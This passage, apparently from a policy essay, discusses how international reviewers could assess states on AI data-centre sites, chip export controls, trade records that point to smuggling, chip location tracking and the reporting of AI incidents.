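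Outsiders can already compare sites. Epoch estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Inspectors could check such estimates, count chips and look at security. They would learn less about safety, because they could not tell by looking at servers whether anyone had tested the model running on them.

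Site findings would therefore help check what states and companies report about training, but would be a poor substitute for reviewing how they test models. They would also identify the country where a building is located, which may not be the country whose regulator supervises the developer.

### What other states could answer for

If reviewers examined only host states, those states could complain of unequal treatment, and other countries would escape responsibility for what they do control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and examines the positions that 47 countries and territories hold in it. It separates the positions held by a country's companies from the activities on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but Switzerland's territory hosts only one. Vietnam's territory hosts four, including the assembly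 and testing of chips, while its own companies hold one. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of connection is enough to show that a government has control.

Outside the host states, the most obvious thing to review is the movement of chips. Taiwan is central because its company TSMC makes almost all the leading AI chips. In *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China*, James (2026) reported in June that new rules would let Taiwan's authorities prosecute the diversion of servers as a crime. A reviewer could check whether a state has such a law and how often the authorities use it.

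Reviewers could learn a lot from ordinary trade records. Epoch's Isabel Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries can record the same shipment differently. A fair review would publish both figures and ask Malaysia to explain them.

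Reviewers might also ask whether a state knows where the chips on its territory are. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, about methods of verifying a chip's location. American policymakers see these methods as a way to detect smuggling, though Feldgoise and two colleagues have also examined their limits. An international review could instead use them to check whether a state's report of its large computing sites is complete.

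Any of these findings would have to be based on a duty the state had accepted. Malaysia never agreed to enforce American export policy, and a review that held it to that policy would appear to serve the US government. A duty to keep a register of large shipments and sites would be more neutral, especially if the US and China had to keep one too.

States without chip factories or large data centres could be reviewed on how they use AI. A review could ask whether a country's hospitals and banks report serious AI failures, whether anyone investigates the reports, and whether developers abroad hear about them. An incident in a country with no frontier developer may be the first sign of a fault in a model used worldwide. Reviewers should assess that country on how well it finds and shares such information, and attribute the faulty model to the state responsible for having it tested.
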